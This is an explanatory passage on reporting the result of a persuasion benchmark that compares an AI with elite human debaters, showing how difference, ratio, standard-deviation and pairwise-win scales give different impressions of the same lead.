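How organisers report a benchmark's result can leave readers with very different impressions, even if the benchmark is perfect. Suppose AI's effect is 12.9 percentage points and the elite debaters' effect is 8.3, as in the 2026 experiments, with a between-persuader standard deviation of 0.7 points and an assumed outcome standard deviation of 20 points.

| Scale | Result | Question it answers |
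|---|---|---|
| Difference | 4.6 pp | How much further does AI move the average persuadee? |
| Ratio | 1.55 | How many conversations does a debater need to match the total effect of one by AI? |
| Difference in between-persuader standard deviations | 6.6 | How exceptional would a debater have to be to match AI? |
| Difference in outcome standard deviations | 0.23 | How large is the lead compared with the variation between single conversations? |
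| Chance that AI does better in one random pair of conversations | 56% | How often would someone who saw one conversation by each find AI ahead? |

The last figure comes from the difference between two random outcomes, one for AI and one for a debater, which has a standard deviation of 20 × √2, or 28.3 points. AI's average lead is 0.16 of that, so if the differences follow a bell curve, AI comes out ahead 56% of the time. With the same lead and 100 conversations on each side, AI's average would be higher than the debaters' about 95% of the time.

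"More than six standard deviations" and "56%" are both correct because they compare AI's lead with different kinds of variation. The first uses the variation in debaters' true effects, which seems to be very small, and the second uses the variation in the outcomes of their conversations, which is very large. The 56% is the same kind of number as OpenAI's percentile, so by that convention this AI system would be at the 56th percentile of elite debaters, even though practically no debater would match its average. The figure of 6.6 standard deviations is the least certain in the table, since it would fall to 2.6 if debaters differed as much as selected laypeople seem to.

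Each pair of conversations involves two different persuadees, so the 56% doesn't show which persuader would have moved the same person further. It therefore doesn't mean that AI would be the better choice for 56% of people.

AI's lead can look larger if we count the people who switched from opposing the proposal to supporting it. Among initial opponents, 48% of those who talked to AI ended up supporting the proposal, compared with 24–34% for the various human groups. This measure is useful to a campaign that needs a majority, but it counts a move from 49 to 51 as a success and a move from 5 to 45 as a failure.

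Ratios become unreliable when effects are small. Among people who answered the follow-up survey, AI's effect was originally 12.9 points and the effect of all human persuaders was 7.3, a ratio of 1.8. Five to ten months later, the effects were 1.9 and 0.4, a ratio of almost five, even though AI's lead had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5. The human effect could also have been zero, which would make the ratio undefined.
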